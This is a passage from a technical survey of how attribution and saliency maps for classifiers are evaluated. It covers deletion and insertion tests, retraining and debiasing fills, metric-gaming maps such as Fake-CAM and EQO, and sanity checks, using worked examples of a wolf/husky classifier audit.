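Their second proposition is that Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of setting it to zero. As stated, the proposition appears to have a sign error. The noise averages one half, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. Starting with the largest weight makes the output rise as fast as possible, which is the worst result on a deletion test. The proposition would be true if the noise lowered the features on average.

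In this example, two features have weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 3, and $b = 0$, so the output starts at $2 + 3 = 5$. Gradient-Input removes the second feature first because its weight times its value is 3, compared with 2 for the first feature. Saliency removes the first feature first. The table gives the deletion score as Picard and colleagues define it, the sum of the outputs after each removal, with noise at its average value.

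| What the test does to a feature | Gradient-Input order | Saliency order | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Gradient-Input |
| Adds noise averaging +0.5 | 5.5 + 6.5 = 12 | 6 + 6.5 = 12.5 | Gradient-Input |
| Adds noise averaging −0.5 | 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 | 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 | Saliency |

The noise fills in the ResNet50 experiment also replaced pixels rather than adding noise to them, so the second proposition doesn't describe them directly. The broader conclusion still holds, as an example with two ordinary fills shows. If the test uses the same constant $c$ for every feature, replacing feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i - c)$, and the best ranking orders features by that quantity. Let the weights again be 2 and 1, but let the features be two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 1.0, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With a black fill, the changes are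 1.2 and 1.0, so the first pixel should rank first, but with a mid-grey fill of 0.5, they are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second pixel should.

The two fills give different results because the black fill tests how much the output depends on each pixel having its actual brightness instead of being black, while the grey fill makes the comparison with grey. Unfamiliar images cannot explain the disagreement, because a linear model responds to a change in the same way everywhere. Users of Integrated Gradients have to make the same choice of comparison when they pick a reference image. A perfectly natural-looking fill would remove the artefacts, but the auditor would still have to decide what to compare the snow with.

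### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour. It then trains networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the maps marked the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

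Hooker et al. tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three datasets using ROAR, which removes the pixels a method ranks as most important and then retrains the network. They trained five networks for each condition. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all seemed to work in an ordinary deletion test, without retraining, but did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. Only methods that averaged squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, or took the variance of those gradients, clearly beat the random ranking.

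A drawback of ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the maps describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy still drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to the original model. Suppose accurate maps mark the snow in every wolf photograph and ROAR removes it. The retrained network might learn to recognize ears and muzzles and do just as well. The maps would then score poorly, even though they correctly showed that the original classifier relied on snow.

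Hooker and colleagues' artificial example has the same weakness. Each data point has 16 features. Four carry a signal about the label, and all 16 share one source of noise. The researchers treat a ranking that puts the 12 signal-free features first as the worst possible. Without retraining, removing those features quickly hurt a linear model's accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the test began to remove the informative features.

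But a least-squares model can use the signal-free features to subtract the shared noise from the other four, because they carry that noise too. Removing them disturbs the original model because it depended on them. ROAR identifies the features that carry information about the label, whereas an auditor wants to know which features the existing model uses.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the gap left by the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network must say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a gap on the same side, and a retrained network can infer the answer from the gap's position. Accuracy then stays high, so the test gives the map a poor score even though it marked the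 right pixels.

To see how much class information the shapes of removed regions can hold, researchers trained a network on those shapes alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the shapes from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. The outline of a removed region can also act as evidence in a network that has not been retrained, for example when a round gap resembles a balloon.

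### A less visible gap

Rong and colleagues responded with a fill that makes the gap harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four adjacent neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, a program solves for all of them together. The resulting test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), uses the original network without retraining it.

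One study checked whether eight attribution methods kept the same ranking when the test removed the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant. With a constant fill and no retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.01, meaning almost no agreement. The study's new fill raised it to 0.58. The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR, which retrains the model.

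Some inconsistencies remained, and the fill may not remove the evidence when the region is large. For example, interpolating from the edges of a gap in the snow would produce a smooth, pale patch. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier responded to any light background at the bottom of the frame, so the patch might keep the probability of "Wolf" high.

ROAR and ROAD also seem to reward some maps for the wrong reason. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) transformed finished maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the gain to blurriness. On three image datasets, maps that removed blurry, connected areas tended to score better. They saw the same pattern in ROAD. An auditor who chose the method with the best score might therefore just be choosing the one with the smoothest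 maps.

### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues prepare the model for the test by training it on incomplete texts, so that it learns how to respond to them. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label and most of its words removed at random. This training lowered average accuracy across six text datasets by only 0.7 percentage points. When they later removed random words, accuracy fell by up to 22.9 points less than it did without the training.

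Training models on text with gaps also changed the scores. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a search for the words that best preserved the prediction got a sufficiency score of −1.65 on ordinary models and 14.16 on models trained with gaps. Lower scores are better, and the negative value means that the ordinary models were slightly more confident with a few words than with the full text. Hase and colleagues explain that a search can more easily find words that push confidence to an extreme when the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Some of the excellent scores on ordinary models therefore came from the models' odd behaviour on incomplete text.

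This is a reasonable solution for a developer who can plan for an audit before training begins. The test then uses the deployed model itself, which is an advantage over ROAR. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot use the method without producing another model. Hase and colleagues tested it only on text, and they caution that it may not completely remove the influence of the random starting weights.

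### Generated fills and combined scores

The most realistic replacement for snow behind a wolf is often more snow, so a generative model may leave the evidence in place even though a realistic replacement seems close to the ideal picture $x^*$. Picard and colleagues use the husky and wolf problem to make this point. If the map correctly ranks the background first, the generator fills the gap with more snow and the output barely changes. If the map ranks the animal first, the generator may paint snow over it and add to the evidence that the classifier relies on.

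In another example, one map selects random pixels and another selects a structured region. An image generator reconstructs nearly the same picture in both cases, so the two maps would get the same deletion score. The test result then depends on the generator's behavior as well as the model's.

Realistic fills did not do well for text either. Hase and colleagues removed random words and averaged a classifier's predictions over likely replacements from a language model. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best simple fill. A likely word may still change what a sentence means, so the original label may no longer apply.

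In 2024, Blücher and colleagues instead used Symmetric Relevance Gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Møller and colleagues used the same difference to evaluate Ra-NEM. The subtraction can help if a fill lowers both curves by the same amount, because the shared error cancels. But it cannot cancel an error that depends on the shape of the removed region, because that shape differs between insertion and deletion.

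Blücher and colleagues got fairly stable rankings with the combined score, but Picard and colleagues found it still unstable when they tested it with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods. The second group suspects that the first used only fills that remove little information. The combined score may therefore be reliable across fills of that kind, but not across fills in general.

### Scores for single maps

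All these remedies are meant mainly for comparing attribution methods fairly, on average over many images, whereas an auditor looks at individual maps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether removal tests are consistent enough to grade a single map.

They borrowed their checks from psychological testing, treating each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods. If the examiners agree, the ranking on one image says something about the next. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

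$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones.

They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. The edge detector was a control because it outlines shapes without using the network. The highest alpha in any version of the test was 0.48, well below the 0.65 often taken as the minimum for reliable agreement. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, the highest was 0.37. With random colours as the fill instead of the average colour, alpha was 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it.

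The methods' average ranking was also unstable. When the test removed the most relevant pixels first, the top-ranked method depended on the fill. When it removed the least relevant pixels first, the edge detector was among the best, although its maps contain no information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps give low ranks to large areas of even colour, which the test can replace with little effect on the network's output.

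A perfect test could also have a low alpha if one method is better for frogs and another for trucks, because the ranking would then change from image to image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these checks, treats a constant ranking as ideal because it makes choosing a method easier, but that isn't evidence that the same ranking holds for every image. The sensitivity to fill and removal order is a clearer sign of a problem with the test, since neither has anything to do with what the network relied on in the original image. Tomsett and colleagues warn against generalizing from their single model and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own models and data.

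### Keeping the same amount of text

The removal procedure can also distort comparisons between attribution methods for language models. Some tests for text use each word's importance score as the probability of keeping that word, which was meant to be gentler than removing every word below a cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the test then keeps more words for a method with higher average scores, and that method may look more faithful simply because the model has more text.

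For example, a map that gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 keeps 2.4 words on average. Halving all the scores leaves the ranking and proportions the same but keeps only 1.2 words. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise the scores $s_i$ of a text with $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

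The paper that introduces Grad-ELLM, an attribution method, repeats the test for different values of $\pi$ and computes the area under the resulting curve. In its experiments with Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

Ordinary deletion and insertion tests avoid this bias because they change the same number of pixels at each step for every map. The correction doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because each word in a sampled text is either intact or replaced entirely by a vector of zeros. Hase and colleagues found that smaller language models could be up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero vectors than with a mask token.

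Huang and Chan also run a version of the test that holds the model's attention fixed. Attention determines how much each word contributes to the processing of the others, and removing one word normally changes it throughout the text. Fixing it at its original values helps to separate the effect of losing the word's content from the effect of the change in attention. This control also has a drawback, because the result describes a model with part of its normal operation switched off.

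### What is left of the first step

A drop after deletion shows that the model's output depends on whether a region holds its original content or a particular fill. Deletion is an experiment on the model under audit, and it can contradict a map that merely looks convincing. But Step 1 requires the stronger claim that the region mattered because of what it showed.

An auditor can support the stronger claim for a single region with a few controls. Covering other areas of the same size and shape with the same fill shows roughly how much the fill alone lowers the output. Trying several fills makes it less likely that an artefact of one fill caused the drop. If black, grey and a patch of real grass all lower the probability of "Wolf" when they cover the snow, but not when they cover the trees, the black shape is no longer a good explanation for the drop. The evidence is also better when the drop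 comes early, while most of the photograph is intact.

A published deletion or insertion score seldom provides this much information. The RISE scores, for instance, use one fill per test and average over the whole curve, including steps where hardly any of the photograph remains. An auditor can't use them to determine whether the drop in output on one wolf photograph came from removing the snow.

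An output that doesn't drop is no safer to interpret, because a fill can preserve the cue it was supposed to remove. The wolf classifier predicts "Wolf" from any light background, so covering the snow with white could leave the output unchanged and make the snow look irrelevant.

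## Faithfulness: what a high score says about the reasons for one prediction

Suppose an auditor has run those controls and is satisfied that "Wolf" lost probability because the snow had gone. Step 2 is the inference from a good score to the claim that the map shows what this one prediction rested on. "Rested on" can mean two things. A region is enough for an output if the model still gives that output when given only that region, and the output needs a region if the model stops giving it once the region is removed. Insertion roughly measures whether the top-ranked parts are enough, and deletion roughly measures whether the output needs them.

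### When either of two cues will do

A hypothetical classifier gives "Wolf" a probability of 0.9 if a picture contains the snow, the wolf's head, or both, and 0 otherwise. If both are present, removing only one doesn't change the probability. The table shows two rankings of the picture's four patches, with the probability at the start and after each step.

| Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion score | Deletion curve | Deletion score |
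|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, sky, body, head | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.7875 |
| Snow, head, body, sky | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3375 |

Both rankings get the best possible insertion score, but on deletion the first gets the worst possible score and the second gets the best. A researcher who reported only insertion would call the two maps equally good, although the first puts the head last. An auditor using the first map would correctly expect "Wolf" for a husky on snow, but would also expect the model to miss a wolf on grass. That second expectation would be wrong, because the head alone brings the probability to 0.9.

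Deletion fails to separate the two rankings in the opposite case, where the classifier gives 0.9 only when the snow and the head are both present. Removing the snow is then enough to bring the output to 0, so both rankings get the best possible deletion score, 0.1125. Only insertion separates them: the ranking with the head last scores 0.1125 and the other scores 0.5625.

A deletion score is also hard to interpret without knowing the lowest possible score for that model. That minimum is 0.3375 if either cue is enough for the model and 0.1125 if it needs both. A score of 0.34 might therefore come from a poor map of a model that needs both cues, or from a perfect map of a model that can use either.

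According to Møller and colleagues, maximizing the insertion area yields the best set of features at every size if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. The either-cue classifier meets this condition, and the ordering "snow, sky, body, head" gives the best set at every size. For example, no single patch beats the snow, and no pair beats the snow and the sky. But this guarantee covers only which patches are enough for the prediction.

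Where the condition fails, no ranking can identify the best set of patches at every size. Suppose the model outputs 0.6 with the snow alone, 0.1 with the head or the body alone, 0.65 with the snow and either of them, and 0.9 with the head and body together, with or without the snow. The snow is the best single patch, but the head and body are the best pair. The ranking that starts with the snow scores 0.65 on insertion, and the one that starts with the head and body scores 0.5875, so the map with the higher score doesn't show which pair of patches works best.

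### Pixels that mean nothing to people

In these examples the top-ranked patch at least shows something a person can name. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident, and found sets that look like scattered dots. For a threshold $\tau$, they wanted a minimal set $S$ with

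$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the dataset's average. Their search starts from the whole image and keeps masking whichever pixel the classifier's confidence depends on least.

On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.99, the average set took up less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. When Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5% of each image, three networks trained on whole images classified the reduced images as accurately as the originals, and with slightly higher confidence (by 0.012 to 0.035 on average). If a map ranked these pixels first, the insertion curve would reach the top within the first 5% of the test.

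Carter and colleagues blame the model and its training data. They call the problem overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions where people see nothing meaningful. The remnants consist of original pixels, unlike adversarial examples, which add a disturbance to the image. New classifiers trained only on such remnants, with 5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, classified the remnants of test images nearly as accurately as ordinary classifiers do full images. Random sets of the same number of pixels worked much worse. On this account, the dots are a real regularity of the benchmark, like the rulers in one of the paper's examples. A skin-cancer classifier used the rulers because dermatologists had placed them next to suspicious spots.

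That argument is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that the remnants hardly transfer between networks. A ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8% on the same remnants, and a VGG16 reached 27.5%. Guessing gives 10%. Carter and colleagues conclude that a flexible model can learn many different patterns from the same data. We would also expect this result if the search had exploited one network's quirks on unfamiliar images, as Hase and colleagues found for searches over text.

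The retraining result may also depend on leaked class information. The search kept the pixels that supported the predicted class, so their positions may reveal that class. A new classifier could then learn to predict the class from those positions, as in Rong and colleagues' experiment with the shapes of removed regions. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues searched with the predicted class instead of the true one, but the two are usually the same on these benchmarks.

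The map and the network are probably both at fault. The map correctly identifies pixels that are enough for this network once the rest are masked, and a network that assigns 99% confidence to "frog" from 50 dots has a real defect. But the prediction for the intact photograph may not have depended on those dots. This is the either-cue problem on a much larger scale, since one photograph may contain many small sets of pixels that are each enough for the prediction.

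An auditor can't turn a set of scattered dots into a rule about future pictures. The size of the set may be more useful than its content, because Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images often had smaller sets. An auditor could therefore treat a very small set as a sign of a doubtful prediction without interpreting the map.

### A good score for an empty map

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built an uninformative map to see which measures would score it poorly. Their Fake-CAM sets every pixel to 1 except the one in the top left corner, which is 0. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks.

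Two of the measures multiply the image by the map and run the classifier on the result. Average Drop is the percentage of confidence lost, and Average Increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. Multiplying by Fake-CAM returns the original photograph minus one pixel, so hardly any confidence is lost. These are the results on ResNet-50, all in percent:

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
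|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |

Fake-CAM beat every real method on Average Drop and Average Increase, but it had the worst deletion score on all six networks and the worst insertion score on five. Its pixels have tied scores, so these two tests have almost no ranking by which to delete or insert them. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) cites Poppi and colleagues as showing that insertion and deletion are easy to tamper with, but their results don't support that.

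The exception is VGG-16, where Fake-CAM scored 35.70 on insertion, higher than Grad-CAM (19.56) and two other real methods. Every pixel but one was tied, so the program presumably ordered the tied pixels arbitrarily. Beating Grad-CAM on insertion is therefore weak evidence in a method's favor, at least on this network.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined measure, Average DCC, which also penalizes maps that highlight too much and maps that change when the method runs again on the highlighted image. Fake-CAM scores 0.01 on it, compared with 75 to 78 for the real methods on ResNet-50. However, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that a trivial map can be manipulated to score high on this measure too. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM but still uses Average Increase as one of its three main measures.

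### Maps that carry the label in their shape

Unlike Fake-CAM, a map that encodes the model's answer may not be easy to spot by eye. Some methods train a selector network to pick a few pixels of each image and a predictor network to name the class from those pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the two networks are trained together, the selection can come to encode the prediction.

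A selector could work out the class from the whole photograph, then mark a patch of sky at the top left for every wolf and at the top right for every husky. The predictor would soon learn this code and classify every animal correctly. The marked pixels would be sufficient by the pair's own test, even though the sky played no part in recognizing the animal.

Jethani and colleagues' check, EVAL-X, replaces the jointly trained predictor with one that learns to estimate the label from any subset of the input. This predictor can't have learned a private code, so it couldn't identify the label from the bits of sky, and the score would fall. They also built an attribution method, REAL-X, on the same principle and had radiologists assess it alongside the numerical tests. But EVAL-X approximates the relationship between labels and pixels in the data, so like ROAR it doesn't show whether the audited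 model used the marked pixels.

Ordinary deletion and insertion tests use a fixed classifier, which can't learn a code from the maps. Ra-NEM keeps this protection, but Yoshikawa and Iwata's fine-tuning weakens it because the classifier adapts to the test. Even a fixed classifier may already respond to certain mask shapes, though, and an optimizer can search for them.

### The same output by another route

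Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, used such a search to optimize the insertion curve directly. Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) searches for five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of an image and maximize the predicted class's score at each size. The map is the average of the five masks.

One question is whether a high insertion score comes from the computation that produced the original prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's.

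To check the steps inside, Zhang and McMillan first ran the intact photograph and switched off channels in the network's last feature block. A channel is one of the grids that Grad-CAM adds up. They removed the most damaging channel first and stopped once the class had lost at least half its probability. Then they repeated the insertion test with the same channels still off. The ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

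should be well below 1 if the map works through the same channels as the original prediction. Switching off equally many channels at random left the ratio at about 0.995, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the loss.

In another check, the researchers started from an all-black image and ran the method toward each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already assign to that image. They counted how often the method reached the requested class. The table gives their results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

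| Method | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ | Requested class from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | not tested |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with value matching | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO with inactive units held back | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

Unconstrained EQO has by far the highest insertion score, but it keeps most of that score without the channels that supported the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. The mechanism is easier to see with the black image, where the fill was a constant colour. The mask could only draw a pattern in shades between black and that colour, and the pattern alone could produce almost any chosen class.

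The last two rows add a filter that Zhang and McMillan call ClipGrad. The stricter variant, value matching, blocks any step of the search that would push a network unit further from its value on the intact photograph. The looser variant only stops the search from activating units that were inactive on that photograph. Both bring $\rho$ back to the range of ordinary methods and still give higher insertion scores than Grad-CAM, so the filter removes the exploit and keeps some of the gain.

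The deletion test did reveal a problem here, as unconstrained EQO had the worst deletion score in all four combinations of dataset and network, with one tie. But the popular practice of subtracting deletion from insertion would have hidden this, so the two scores need to be read separately. On this ResNet50, the difference is 0.642 for unconstrained EQO, 0.533 for its best constrained version and 0.424 for Grad-CAM, which ranks the rerouted map first. The combined score also ranks it first on ImageNet with VGG16.

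Much of this may be an extreme case of the unfamiliar-image problem, and Zhang and McMillan allow that a less visible fill such as ROAD's could limit it. They also list weaknesses in their ratio: it covers only one block of the network, switching channels off may itself create unnatural states, and no threshold separates an acceptable value from a bad one. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, unconstrained EQO scored 0.453 on a patch-based version of the ratio, while two ordinary methods scored 0.467 and 0.462. The black-image test still separated the constrained and unconstrained versions of EQO on that model, at 0.1% against 99.5%.

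None of this shows that the maps auditors commonly use are rerouted. Grad-CAM and RISE do not optimize the insertion score, and their ratios look normal. The risk grows when someone designs or selects a method by its score.

### Definitions that rank the same explanations in opposite order

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure of faithfulness fits every use, which suggests that finding a correct measure won't settle these conflicts. They construct a model with four features and a score of 20 for the full input, and three explanations of that output. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

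They grade each explanation in three ways. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness treat its two highest-valued features as the rationale. The third measure, infidelity, compares the explanation's values $\phi_j$ with the actual drops. In this example it is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{j=1}^{4} \Big( \phi_j - \big[ s(x) - s(x^{\setminus j}) \big] \Big)^2$$

where $s(x^{\setminus j})$ is the score without feature $j$.

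| Values for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. The first gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, yet it scores worst on the other two. The model isn't unusual either, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because neither noise nor faulty fill values cause it.

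Shanklin and colleagues trace it to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the responses into one number. They express eight existing measures in terms of these choices. Comprehensiveness and Samek and colleagues' area over the perturbation curve test whether disturbing the marked features changes the model's score. Sufficiency and the insertion score test whether the marked features are enough for a high score without the rest. Marking a set of features doesn't specify which of these properties is meant, so the evaluator has to justify the choice of measure by how the map will be used.

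Their test case is the notice in which an American lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed picking these reasons with Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's score over every order in which the factors could change from an approved applicant's values to the refused applicant's. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to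 check it.

Scoring each factor by what happens when it alone changes doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The wolf classifier with two interchangeable cues has the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer only a way to make the choice visible and argue about it, not a universal rule.

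An auditor wants to predict failures, and different predictions require different comparisons. To predict which wolves the model will miss, the auditor should ask which parts of the image are necessary for the "Wolf" output, which is closer to deletion. Insertion is closer to the question of whether snow is enough to produce a false "Wolf" label. These matches are only approximate. An insertion test shows the snow on a blurred canvas, while a real photo of a husky on snow also includes the husky, whose muzzle may count against "Wolf". A better comparison for predicting false "Wolf" labels would keep the snow and replace the animal.

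### What a failed test establishes

Deletion and insertion tests are most useful when a map fails them. Many different maps can earn a high score, some for bad reasons. But a map has missed what drives the output if deleting its top-ranked regions changes the output no more than deleting random ones, under every reasonable fill, and restoring them first does no better than restoring random ones. This result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a wolf looks like. The tests would have detected Fake-CAM on most networks, and they can show that a convincing map of the ears and muzzle is wrong when the classifier uses only the snow.

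The argument holds best for complete rankings, because a test at one cut-off can give a region that matters the worst possible score. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 when at least two of the snow, the head and the body are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing only the snow leaves the output at 0.9, and keeping only the snow gives 0, so the snow gets the worst possible score for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A ranking that starts with the snow, then the head, then the body still gets the best possible area on both tests, 0.3375 for deletion and 0.5625 for insertion.

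Losing to a random order counts against a map, but losing to an optimized order may mean very little, since by insertion score alone every ordinary method in Zhang and McMillan's comparison lost to a method that could produce class predictions from a black image. "Every reasonable fill" is also a demanding condition, because a pale fill can pass for the snow it covers. And a method that fails on average may still have produced a good map of the photograph the auditor is examining.

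Failing a test is also evidence only against the claim being tested. A plain gradient map can do worse than a random order on deletion, as Samek and colleagues found on one dataset, and still correctly show how the model's score responds to tiny changes in each pixel. But an auditor who wants to know what happens when the snow is removed has good reason to discard the map.

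## Plausible maps of models that rely on other cues

Suppose the map for a photograph of a wolf covers the wolf and leaves the snow blank. An auditor would probably conclude that the classifier recognizes wolves by their appearance, and stop looking for a flaw. That conclusion assumes that Step 3, the inference from the map to the cue the model used, is sound. But the attribution method may mark the animal in every picture, whatever the model has learned. Or the model may depend on that region but use a feature that huskies share, such as grey fur. It may also rely on a property of the whole picture, or on a small detail that the map is too coarse to separate from the animal. Deletion and insertion tests catch some of these problems and miss others.

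### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that describes the network should change when the weights change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the weights with random ones, either throughout the network in stages or in one layer at a time, and comparing the new map with the original. It also compares maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The second network can't have learned what a wolf looks like, so its maps should differ. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes this shuffled-label test too.

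The 2018 paper uses a linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, as an example. Its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes whenever the weights do. But some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which can hide the change. If $x_1 = 1$ is a white pixel and $x_2 = 0$ is a black one, the product is $(w_1, 0)$. After a program drops the sign and rescales the map to a maximum of 1, the map is $(1, 0)$ for any nonzero $w_1$ and any $w_2$, so it highlights the white pixel in every such model.

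*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect in real networks. A handwritten 3 was still visible in a gradient-times-input map from a network trained on randomized data. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation kept the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. Modified versions of both methods lost most of this structure.

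*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's weights or training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found, more narrowly, that methods which alter the backward pass and add up only positive contributions are insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers. That is still a serious limitation for an auditor, because the higher layers combine patterns such as ears and snow into a class. A map that doesn't depend on their weights could look the same whether those layers use the ears or the snow.

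Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to nearly zero when the researchers randomized just the last layer. But the researchers suggest that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so part of the change may be noise.

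*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. HiT's maps changed greatly, but that result does not justify the paper's conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. A method that ranked HiT's patches in reverse order would get the same rank correlations, so it would also pass. A deletion test would catch that method, because the test would remove the least important patches first.

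Deletion is less dependable at catching a method that ignores the model. Such a method might always rank the wolf's head first, followed by the body, the snow and the sky. This ranking had a poor deletion score of 0.4375 on the earlier four-patch classifier, which relies mostly on snow. If another classifier swaps the contributions of the snow and the head, the same ranking scores a nearly perfect 0.2375. The method could therefore do well on average across ordinary classifiers and fail on the flawed one. This may partly explain why Guided Backprop seemed to work in Hooker and colleagues' deletion test without retraining.

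These are accidents of how a method works, but someone can also alter a model deliberately so that its maps mislead.

### The right place but an unknown property

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compared maps with human annotations to find patterns in a model's behaviour. If $S$ is the set of features the map marks and $G$ the set a person marks, they compute

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \mathrm{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \mathrm{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

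Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the two sets are identical. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is 1 when the map includes everything the person marked, and saliency coverage (SC) is 1 when the map includes nothing outside the marked area. For ImageNet photographs, $G$ was the box around the labelled object, and $S$ was the five regions that LIME ranked highest for a ResNet50.

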